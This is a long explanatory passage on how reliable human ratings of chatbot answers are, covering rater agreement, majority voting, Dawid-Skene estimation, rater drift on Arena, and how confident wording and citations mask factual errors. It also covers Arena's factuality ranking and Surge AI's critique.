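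For fact-checking, the low kappa score is the most useful warning, because the buyer wants to find false claims and these raters mostly disagreed about which claims were false. A kappa of 0 is also a fair result for a rater who marks everything true, unless there was nothing false to find. However, kappa can depend here on a handful of disputed items. A clearer report would give agreement on each label separately. Of the two raters' 180 "true" verdicts, 166 (92%) matched the other rater's verdict on the same item. Of their 20 "false" verdicts, only six (30%) did.

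### What a majority vote can correct

Developers often buy several labels for each item and take the majority. Suppose that five raters judge a claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Five mediocre raters voting as a group are right about 68% of the time, and 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time. Voting works here because their errors are random and tend to cancel out.

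If each rater has only a 44% chance of being right, five raters produce a correct majority 39% of the time and 101 raters about 11%, so adding raters makes the result worse. This is systematic error, in which raters tend to make the same mistakes. On a question with two possible answers, carelessness alone can't produce it, since a rater who guesses at random is right half the time. Something must be leading raters to the wrong answer, such as a popular misconception or, in the ibuprofen case, better writing.

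The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If all five copy their answer from the same chatbot, the buyer pays for five labels but gets only as much information as one would provide.

Majority votes can work well on suitable tasks. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues hired six German speakers through Prolific to decide whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the raters' labels, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). When the raters were unanimous, agreement rose to 96.3%. The expert's average kappa with individual raters was 0.65, whereas the raters' average with one another was 0.47. We would expect this pattern if each rater had a roughly correct idea of hostility plus some random error, and the expert had less of that error.

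The check is weaker evidence about fact-checking, because a German speaker who follows the news can usually judge a comment's hostility by reading it, while verifying a claim about how ibuprofen affects blood platelets requires outside knowledge. The check also relied on a single expert, who used the same definition of hostility as the raters.

The study also shows that a poorly designed question can cause disagreement. In an early pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked raters for one overall judgment, and their kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.175. The researchers then replaced this with two questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.49 in the next pilot and 0.43 in the main study. Separating the questions also showed that raters agreed more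 about what a comment referred to than about whether it was negative.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

An ordinary majority vote counts every rater equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They had patient records in mind, but the method also works for labels:

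1. Take the majority verdict on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that rater marks true claims true and false claims false.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose that two raters mark a claim true and a third marks it false. According to the estimates, all three mark 95% of true claims true, but the first two also mark 80% of false claims true, while the third marks only 10% of them true. If 90% of all claims are true, the probability that a claim is true and receives these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.041. The probability that it is false and receives them is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.058. The claim therefore has a 59% probability of being false, even though two of the three raters marked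 it true.

In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the Dawid-Skene method beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points with five expert raters, five mediocre ones and two who were usually wrong. Without the two bad raters, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. It was largest, at 8.7 to 10.8 points, when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Weighting each vote by a single reliability score barely improved on majority voting, so estimating each rater's misses and false alarms separately seems to matter.

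In the simulation, however, every item had a true answer and ten of the twelve raters were right more often than not. If most raters share a misconception, the Dawid-Skene method starts from their wrong answer and may rate the one pharmacist who disagrees as unreliable. It would then also give less weight to the pharmacist's other labels.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to preferences by estimating how each rater confuses the verdicts "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". It gives a pair more weight in training when reliable raters agree on it, so a 5 to 0 vote counts for more than a 3 to 2 vote. In the paper's tests, this produced better models than standard methods. But raters also agree when they all make the same mistake, so if all five prefer the polished answer about ibuprofen, that pair gets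 the highest weight.

The approach also assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference, which Huang and colleagues describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. The summary can hide real differences of opinion. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to two sets of conversation safety ratings, and the resulting labels diverged from the spread of opinion among the raters. This matters if the buyer wants to know how many people object to an answer, but much less if the question is whether a drug interaction exists.

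### Consistency over time

A vendor can ask an expert to review a sample of each rater's labels, but disagreement with the expert doesn't prove that the rater was careless. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a careful rater and a careful expert from that population will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% for a rater who tosses a coin.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how many labels an expert would need to review to tell good raters from poor ones. On three of the four preference datasets, even an ideal reviewer would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling. The researchers propose showing raters some pairs of responses twice and checking whether they make the same choice. This method needs no expert and isn't affected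 by differences in taste between people.

Raters often contradict themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With 75 comparisons, the overall result has a margin of error of at least 10 percentage points either way. The inconsistency is still striking, because the participants were judging answers to their own questions and should have known what they wanted.

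A repeat test can't distinguish carelessness from a preference that was never firm. In Liu and colleagues' model, the expected agreement is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the share of pairs the rater judges carefully and δ measures how unsettled the rater's choices are even when careful. An agreement rate of 68% means that η(1 − δ) is 0.36. The raters could have answered at random on 64% of the pairs and consistently on the rest, or judged every pair carefully and often changed their minds. A bonus might fix carelessness, but it won't make anyone's preferences firmer. The test also misses some bad raters, because someone who marks every claim true will do the same when the test is repeated.

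Raters' standards can also drift over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

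The models hadn't changed, so the cause had to be the voters, their prompts or the website. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, when they looked only at easy English prompts, and when they compared votes cast between changes to the website. Individual voters also rejected both answers more often over time. Arena identifies voters by network address, so some apparent individuals may be several people sharing a connection. But later newcomers were also harsher in their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers. People seem to have raised their standards as AI improved, or become better at noticing flaws.

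Their choice between the two answers was much steadier. In 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A verdict on whether an answer is acceptable may therefore mean something different a year later, while a choice between two answers is easier to compare over time. A developer that needs verdicts on acceptability can measure the drift by including some unchanged answers in every batch. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's results using votes on other unchanged models, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

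### Whether there is a preference to measure

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that some raters' choices express no real preference. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that bore little relation to each other. Many seem to have had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

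People's ratings of chatbots can also be inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model answers, one rater scored a standard greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because the exchange offers almost nothing to have a preference about. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people form on the spot. Another rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, possibly because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

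The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had changed the score for an identical exchange by at least 15 points, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. They chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the result doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. A better indication is that raters' scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 comparisons (about 20%) between nearly identical exchanges.

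In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. One rater scored a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and an equivalent request in different words at 0. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Their inconsistency therefore tends toward lower scores, so a majority vote won't cancel it out. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

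This shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the remaining raters were right. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour harsh raters as well as thoughtful ones. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They also consider the simpler explanation that the raters weren't paying attention, but say the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks. This makes inattention a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a person can pass a few checks and lose focus later.

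Factual claims avoid part of this problem, because whether ibuprofen interferes with aspirin doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a forced guess is no more informative than the three scores for "Hello". In surveys, adding a "don't know" option can change the results dramatically, which is another reason to let fact-checkers skip claims.

A rater's preference may be firm and consistent but not the one the buyer meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The second rater could prefer the reassuring answer about ibuprofen every time, and agree with every other rater who reads the word the same way. Repeat tests won't reveal the misunderstanding, so the developer would have to ask raters what they thought the question meant, or compare how different groups apply the word.

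## Why the preferred answer is not always the accurate one

Raters can understand the question, pay attention and agree with one another but still choose the less accurate answer, because they are judging overall quality, and accuracy is only one part of it.

Suppose someone planning five days in Lisbon asks for help. One answer gives a day-by-day plan with tram routes and places to eat, but gets a museum's closing day wrong. The other lists four famous sights and makes no mistakes. A careful rater who looks up the closing day may still prefer the plan because, with that one correction, it is far more useful than the list. Say the rater gives the plan 3 points for its detail, takes off 1.5 for the mistake, and gives the list 0.5. The gap is 1, so by the Bradley-Terry formula about 73% of raters with the same priorities would choose the plan. If they all missed the mistake, the gap would be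 2.5 and the share about 92%.

Raters choose the plan whether or not they notice its mistake about the museum, and the labels look identical, but a developer would want to treat them differently. Raters who knew about the mistake expressed a real preference, while those who missed it judged an answer they wrongly believed to be correct. If the mistake had been about ibuprofen, many of the raters who missed it would have changed their minds on learning of it.

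### How much a factual error costs an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much each kind of flaw lowers an answer's rating. They gathered 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models of the time, plus reference versions from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers on Prolific scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained each of ten errors:

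- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's limits, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- the wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers kept the groups separate because looking for errors changes how people judge an answer overall. They confirmed this by also asking the error-checkers for an overall score. Those scores followed the errors more closely than the other group's scores did.

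They then used a regression to estimate how many points each error took off the overall score. Refusals lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it by much less. Four of the ten errors had no measurable effect, but these were also the rarest, appearing in under 1% of texts, so there was little data to detect one.

The penalty for factual errors may be small because the raters who gave overall scores didn't notice the errors, rather than because they care little about facts. The error-checkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on Gwet's AC1) than about refusals (0.94), and if their verdicts were often wrong, the regression would underestimate the true penalty. Either way, training on overall scores like these gives a model a much stronger signal against refusing than against making factual errors.

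Inattention is a poor explanation for the result, because the raters were clearly reading the answers. When the researchers planted answers that a model had written for a completely different request, raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But raters could pass this test just by reading both answers, so it doesn't show how many of them checked facts.

Raters also marked the planted answers as less factual, although a true statement about baking bread stays true when someone pastes it under a question about tax. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences how they judge each error. An accuracy score may therefore partly reflect the rater's general opinion of the answer, even when the form has a separate box for accuracy.

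### Confident wording hides mistakes

In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 new answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves for each kind of error. These are the shares of answers that each group found to contain a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
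|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. A buyer who relied on the crowdworkers would conclude that the authoritative answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. More labels from the same kind of rater wouldn't correct this systematic error.

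The researchers describe their own column as a useful but not unbiased estimate of the true error rates. It covers 300 answers across five versions of the instructions, or about 60 per version, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. Cautious answers may also have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The gap between the columns is much harder to explain by chance.

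Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. However, they paid 60p for each pair of answers and reported median pay of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for every error on the list. Someone working that quickly might look something up if an answer sounds uncertain, but has no reason to if it sounds confident.

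More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall ratings. A third group of raters scored how assertive each answer was, and the correlation with overall quality was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For complex language it was 0.53. The correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the ratings, since a good answer may also come across as more assertive. There were also exceptions, as raters found Command 52B less assertive than other models whose answers they rated equally good. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command, but the raters didn't know which model had written each answer.

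These models are long obsolete, and current ones make different mistakes. But the experiment is mainly about the people reading the models' answers, and there is little reason to think that a confident tone no longer influences readers.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers had a model write deliberately flawed answers and asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. False claims are harder to notice than grammatical mistakes because they usually look the same as true ones.

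### Citations that support nothing

Models that search the web attach links to their claims, which should make checking easier. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues studied how these links affect votes in *Search Arena* (2025). Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they used a section of the Arena site to collect 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from 13 models with web search. They added features of the answers, such as length and the number of sources, to the Bradley-Terry formula to see which were associated with winning.

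Voters favoured longer answers and answers with more sources. To test whether the sources' content mattered, the researchers had a language model split each answer from 780 conversations into claims, read the linked pages, and judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Human experts checked some of these verdicts.

The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In both cases, an answer that is ahead by one unit on the study's scale wins about 57% of the time against an otherwise evenly matched answer. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

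The near-tie between supporting and irrelevant citations suggests that many voters count the links without opening them. Some irrelevant citations would fool even a reader who opened them, because the page covers a related subject or the claim differs slightly from what the page says. Contradicting citations may have been too rare in the 780 conversations for an effect to show up, so the result does not establish that voters are indifferent to them. The study is also observational, and answers with more links may be better in ways it did not measure.

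This means a developer's model could gain votes by adding links, whether or not they support its claims. A voter who saw the false ibuprofen answer with four links to pages about painkillers might well trust it more.

### What voters do notice

Votes also carry some information about content. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, used GPT-4.1 to analyse about 5,100 contests from the same site. For each question, the model listed the facts a good answer should contain, about 12 on average, and checked which of them each answer covered. When voters picked a winner, that answer had clearly better coverage 54% of the time, compared with about a third if the result had been guessed from a win, a loss and a tie. For seven of the eight types of question, voters chose the answer with clearly worse coverage in 14% to 19% of cases.

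This is evidence that people reward useful content, but not that they reward truth. GPT-4.1 drew its list partly from the two answers, so a false claim in either could end up on the list and earn credit.

A smaller experiment by Miroyan and colleagues is more encouraging. They entered the same Gemini model with and without web search on Arena's ordinary chat site, hiding the links so voters couldn't count them. Neither version had a clear lead across all 544 contests. But on questions that asked for a specific fact, voters preferred the version with search, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The researchers tested several types of question, which makes one such result less surprising, and voters may have been responding to precise dates and figures rather than correct ones. Still, the result fits the pattern from InstructGPT, where raters seemed to penalise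 the falsehoods they caught.

People can also reasonably prefer an answer for more than its accuracy. A refusal contains no false claims but helps no one, so the heavy penalty for refusals in Hosking and colleagues' study makes sense. Style matters too, because a correct answer does the person taking aspirin little good if they can't follow it or give up halfway through. A plain layout with the warning at the top might get them to phone the pharmacist.

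### Arena's check on its own votes

Arena launched a ranking on 14 July 2026 that combines users' votes with an automated fact check. Arena said in its announcement that checking claims by hand is slow and that votes may not always reflect accuracy. It has a commercial interest here because it sells evaluations to model developers, according to its *FAQ*. But its reputation depends on users' votes, so it has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

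Arena describes the method in some detail:

1. It picks contests at random and extracts individual claims from both answers. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but an opinion about how well the president is doing does not.
2. AI agents search for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.
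3. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the contest on factuality, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.
4. It fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to the votes and the factuality results together, with a default weight of 25% on factuality.

An answer that makes no checkable claims ties on factuality with an answer whose claims are true on the whole, and beats one whose claims are false on the whole. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, only the vote counts.

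Arena had labelled over 2 million claims by the launch, about 1.3 million of them from some 130,000 ordinary text contests. The average text answer contained five claims, and the agents judged 87% of the claims true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%). Answers from models with web search did slightly better per claim, at 89%, but averaged nearly ten claims. On the same assumption, more than two-thirds of ten-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 69%).

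Errors probably aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a question may get several claims wrong at once. In the extreme case, where every answer is either entirely true or entirely false, only 13% of text answers would contain an error. The real figure depends on how much errors cluster, which an average across all claims can't show. Some of the errors will also be trivial.

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between votes and factuality. This is partly because a model that often declines to answer does well on factuality but badly with voters, while a long answer full of facts may look thorough and win the vote despite its mistakes. A model's popularity is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, though voters may still care about truth.

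The votes alone did not show some differences between developers. As Arena raised the weight on factuality, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models mostly rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's mostly fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Nearly every developer's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, despite several newer releases. These results cover the models available in July 2026, and all five American developers have released new ones since.

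Models were most accurate on mathematical tasks and least accurate on legal and government ones. The differences were slight, but readers are likely to act on the answer to a legal question and unlikely to spot an error in it.

### Correcting for style

Before it had a fact-checker, Arena tried to remove the influence of style by statistics. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of the answer and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. With length alone, the formula becomes:

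P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γz), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, and γ measures how much voters favour longer answers. Because the difference in length is divided by the total length, 20 extra words barely count when the answers are 520 and 500 words long (z is about 0.02), but count a good deal when they are 40 and 20 (about 0.33). The regression estimates γ from all the votes at once. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the regression attributes some of those wins to length, which lowers the model's own score.

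The rankings changed noticeably. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect.

Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. The correct ibuprofen answer was two sentences in a neutral tone, so it would have started at a disadvantage regardless of its accuracy.

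Other evaluators use similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a voting site that adjusts for an answer's loading time, length and formatting. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied the idea to a test judged by a language model, estimating which answer the model would have preferred if both had been the same length. This raised the test's correlation with Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. However, that makes it a better predictor of users' votes, which don't always favour the accurate answer.

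Style control can't identify a false claim. If the right and wrong answers about ibuprofen had the same length, layout and tone, a user's vote would count in full even if it went to the wrong one. Style control can also penalise better answers. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better, and their regression can't separate the two. The right adjustment for style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search ranking because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

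### Scoring accuracy separately

The more direct remedy is to score accuracy separately. Wu and Aji had their judges rate several qualities independently and kept a separate ranking for each. Separate ratings significantly improved the language models' judgments, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly change the crowdworkers'. That result fits with crowdworkers having marked misplaced answers as less factual. A separate question about accuracy helps only if the rater has the knowledge or the time to answer it.

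Arena's claim-by-claim check avoids this problem by having AI agents, instead of voters, check the facts. The result then depends on how reliably the agents do this and how much weight the factuality score gets.

The right weight is a matter of judgement. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends the default of 25% on the grounds that its checks are "very pedantic" and that most people would prefer a detailed answer that is 90% true to a thin one that is entirely true, unless the stakes are extremely high. The Lisbon traveller would probably agree, but someone combining two medicines might not.

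In a simplified case with only two models, a 25% weight for factuality makes the combined result 0.75 times the first model's share of the votes plus 0.25 times its average factuality result, where 0.5 is a tie. A model that wins 60% of the votes keeps its lead unless its factuality result falls below 0.2, which would take a very lopsided series of defeats. A model that wins 52% loses its lead if its factuality result is below 0.44. The weight therefore matters most among closely matched models, such as those at the top of the ranking. However, the default ranking still doesn't include factuality, so users have to switch on the one that does.

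Averaging claims also has a drawback, because it gives every claim the same weight. Suppose the polished ibuprofen answer makes nine true statements about how the two drugs work and one false statement that they don't interact. It would score about 90%, count as true overall, and tie with an answer that made no checkable claims and only told the person to ask a pharmacist. A pharmacist would fail the polished answer because its false claim could hurt someone.

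## Skimmed ratings and careful ratings

A rater gives a skimmed rating from a quick impression, without checking any of the answer's claims. To give a careful rating, the rater reads the whole answer and checks its claims by opening the citations, searching for the facts, running the code or redoing the sums. The distinction depends on what the rater does, not on who the rater is or how long the rating takes.

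A pharmacist who glances at the two ibuprofen answers and picks the better-organised one has given a skimmed rating. The pharmacist may still be right, since an expert can spot a familiar mistake at a glance, but a buyer who paid for a check hasn't received one. A bus driver who reads both answers, looks up the interaction on a health service's website and picks the second has given a careful rating. That rating can still be wrong, because the driver might misread the page and, on many medical questions, wouldn't know what to look up.

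A rater who spends twenty minutes comparing the answers without opening another page falls between skimming and careful rating. Thorough reading can reveal that an answer contradicts itself or misses the question, but it won't reveal a false date. A rater might also find a dangerous mistake in the first paragraph and stop there. That is often a sensible way to choose between two answers, but it leaves the remaining claims unchecked and without factuality labels.

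### What raters read

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people on Prolific read pairs of chatbot answers. The text stayed blurred except where the rater pointed the mouse, so the researchers could follow each person's reading almost word by word. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and each rater earned $3 for a tutorial and ten judgements.

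Raters paused on about 55% of the words. People normally pass over words like "a" and "the" as they read, so raters didn't necessarily ignore the other 45%. They seldom skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. Many had clearly made up their minds before they reached the end.

Pairs of raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315), so slow reading was not a sign of a reliable rating. Those who disagreed also switched between the two answers more often, and seem to have been hesitating. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed.

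The share of words that raters read made no difference to how often they agreed, which de Langis and colleagues take as a sign that skimming need not harm quality. That may be true of overall preferences, but it gives little assurance to a buyer who wants fact-checks, because three raters who all skip the last paragraph can agree with one another and still miss a false claim in it. The mouse-tracking also made reading slower and less natural than usual.

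### Surge AI's case against Arena

In December 2025 Surge AI published a blog post titled "LMArena is a cancer on AI", attacking Arena, which was then called LMArena. The post argues that Arena's voters skim, that their skimming changes which answers win, and that careful raters would choose differently. It concludes that the ranking rewards length, formatting and confidence over truth, and that no statistical correction can fix it.

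For the first premise, Surge AI writes that voters "spend two seconds skimming" and then click, but it offers no data for this figure. At a typical 240 words a minute, a person reads eight words in two seconds, too few to finish the first sentence of most answers. In a second post, in May 2026, Surge AI placed the two seconds after the voter had read the answer, which is a much milder criticism.

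The evidence for the second premise is a handful of contests. In one, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In another, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan's area is about 64 square inches (π × 4.5²) and the rectangular pan's is 117, so anyone with a calculator could have caught the mistake in under a minute. The second post adds a contest in which a user wanted to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer gave a five-year plan with sample portfolios, while the losing answer pointed out that the goal would require a ten-million-fold return.

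These examples show that voters sometimes reward falsehoods, but not how often, because Surge AI picked them from a site with millions of votes to make its point.

The third premise rests on an audit in which Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers already knew which answer had won, or how it counted ties. Any of these could greatly change the figure. A reviewer who knows that a vote came from a supposedly careless public may look harder for reasons to overturn it.

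Surge AI sells careful ratings, so it gains if developers stop trusting free ones. It also competes with Arena for evaluation work. Surge says on its blog that Microsoft used Surge's human evaluations to benchmark MAI-Thinking-1. Surge's argument may still be right, but its commercial interest is a good reason to want the missing details of the audit.

### Antidote, the careful alternative

The May 2026 post launched Antidote, a model ranking that Surge AI presents as the opposite of Arena. Lawyers grade legal reasoning, doctors grade medical advice and engineers grade code. According to Surge AI, these raters read every word, check every citation, run every piece of code and spend "up to hours on a single response". The post doesn't give the typical time per response or the rate of agreement between raters.

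The prompts come from problems the raters had themselves, often weeks earlier, so a programmer may already know which fix worked. That knowledge helps in spotting false answers, which is hard for most chatbot users because they usually ask about things they don't know. Surge AI describes the goal as finding the answer a person would still be glad to have a month later, though the raters predict this rather than waiting a month.

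In two of its examples, raters found errors by checking what a model had written. In the first, a model answered a question about how to repair dopamine receptors and cited real pages in PubMed, a database of medical research. Raters with a background in pharmacology and neuroscience opened the pages and found that the papers had nothing to do with the model's claims. Voters in the Search Arena study had rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. In the second example, a user wanted a town to live in near Latham, in upstate New York. A rater who lived in the area looked up the restaurants one model recommended and found that most did not exist. That check took local knowledge and some patience, but no professional training.

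If careful raters choose differently from voters, the two rankings ought to differ, but it is hard to tell whether they do. Google's Gemini 4 models hold the first three places in the text ranking for 22 November (Arena, 2026), but they are missing from the Antidote table in Surge AI's *Benchmarks*. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 appear in both. They are one point apart in Arena, which means each would win about half of their contests. In Antidote, Fable 5 leads by 57 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means it would win about 58%. The careful raters may have noticed a difference that voters missed, but they also judged different questions under different instructions.

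Antidote's ratings are careful, but they also measure preference rather than accuracy. Surge AI tells its raters to reward taste and candour as well as correctness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranks only 18th of 47 models on Antidote, although OpenAI's models did well when Arena added a fact check.

### How often careful raters overrule voters

Arena's founders ran a better-documented check than Surge AI's while the site was still a university project. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, took 160 random contests between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers again without seeing the models' names, and to check facts with a search engine. The students spent three to five minutes on each contest. Answers on the site averaged roughly 200 words, so reading both would have taken well over a minute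 and left time to look up perhaps one or two claims.

| Contests against | Voters and experts agree | Two experts agree | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% | 81% | 89% and 87% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% | 76% | 83% and 89% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, but they attribute most of the gap between the two kinds of agreement to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This supports part of Surge AI's case, even though Chiang and colleagues had good reason to defend the votes.

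The agreement rates look less impressive next to the win rates. Someone who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have matched the first expert in about 89% of the Llama-2 contests, while the real voters matched that expert in 73%. When one model is much better than the other, raw agreement is a poor measure of how carefully people voted.

Voters and experts both found GPT-4-Turbo clearly better, but its win rate was 6 to 13 percentage points higher among experts. Checking facts widened the stronger model's lead in these contests. However, the models were unevenly matched and are now obsolete, and the same amount of error could easily reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models.

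*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) reports a second check, on questions about images. Three doctoral students judged 100 contests that users had already voted on. They agreed with the users 56% of the time and with one another 59% of the time, or 72% and 77% with ties left out. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original Arena paper, so this was another check by insiders. The students gave their own preferences and were not told to check facts, so their ratings may not have been careful in the sense used here.

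The significance of Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate depends on how it treated ties. If ties are included, VisionArena's students disagreed with users 44% of the time and with one another 41% of the time, so Surge AI's reviewers disagreed with voters only somewhat more often than the students disagreed among themselves. The VisionArena figures are based on 100 contests and could be off by up to ten points. If ties are excluded, the students disagreed with users only 28% of the time, and Surge AI's reviewers agreed with voters less often than expected by chance. That would be surprising, and would suggest that Arena's users were systematically wrong or that the 500 votes weren't a fair sample.

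Chou and colleagues also compared the experts' ranking of the models with the users' ranking. Four experts labelled 516 contests spread across the pairs of models, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. Unreliable individual votes can still produce a sensible ranking, at least when the models range from very weak to very strong.

### Whether voters care

LMArena, in a post from before it changed its name, argues that its votes are "high-quality because they're grounded in genuine interest". Its voters ask their own questions, are unpaid, and don't have to vote if they are unsure. LMArena also says they include subject experts whom labelling firms couldn't hire. A paid rater working through strangers' questions against a deadline may well care less about the answers.

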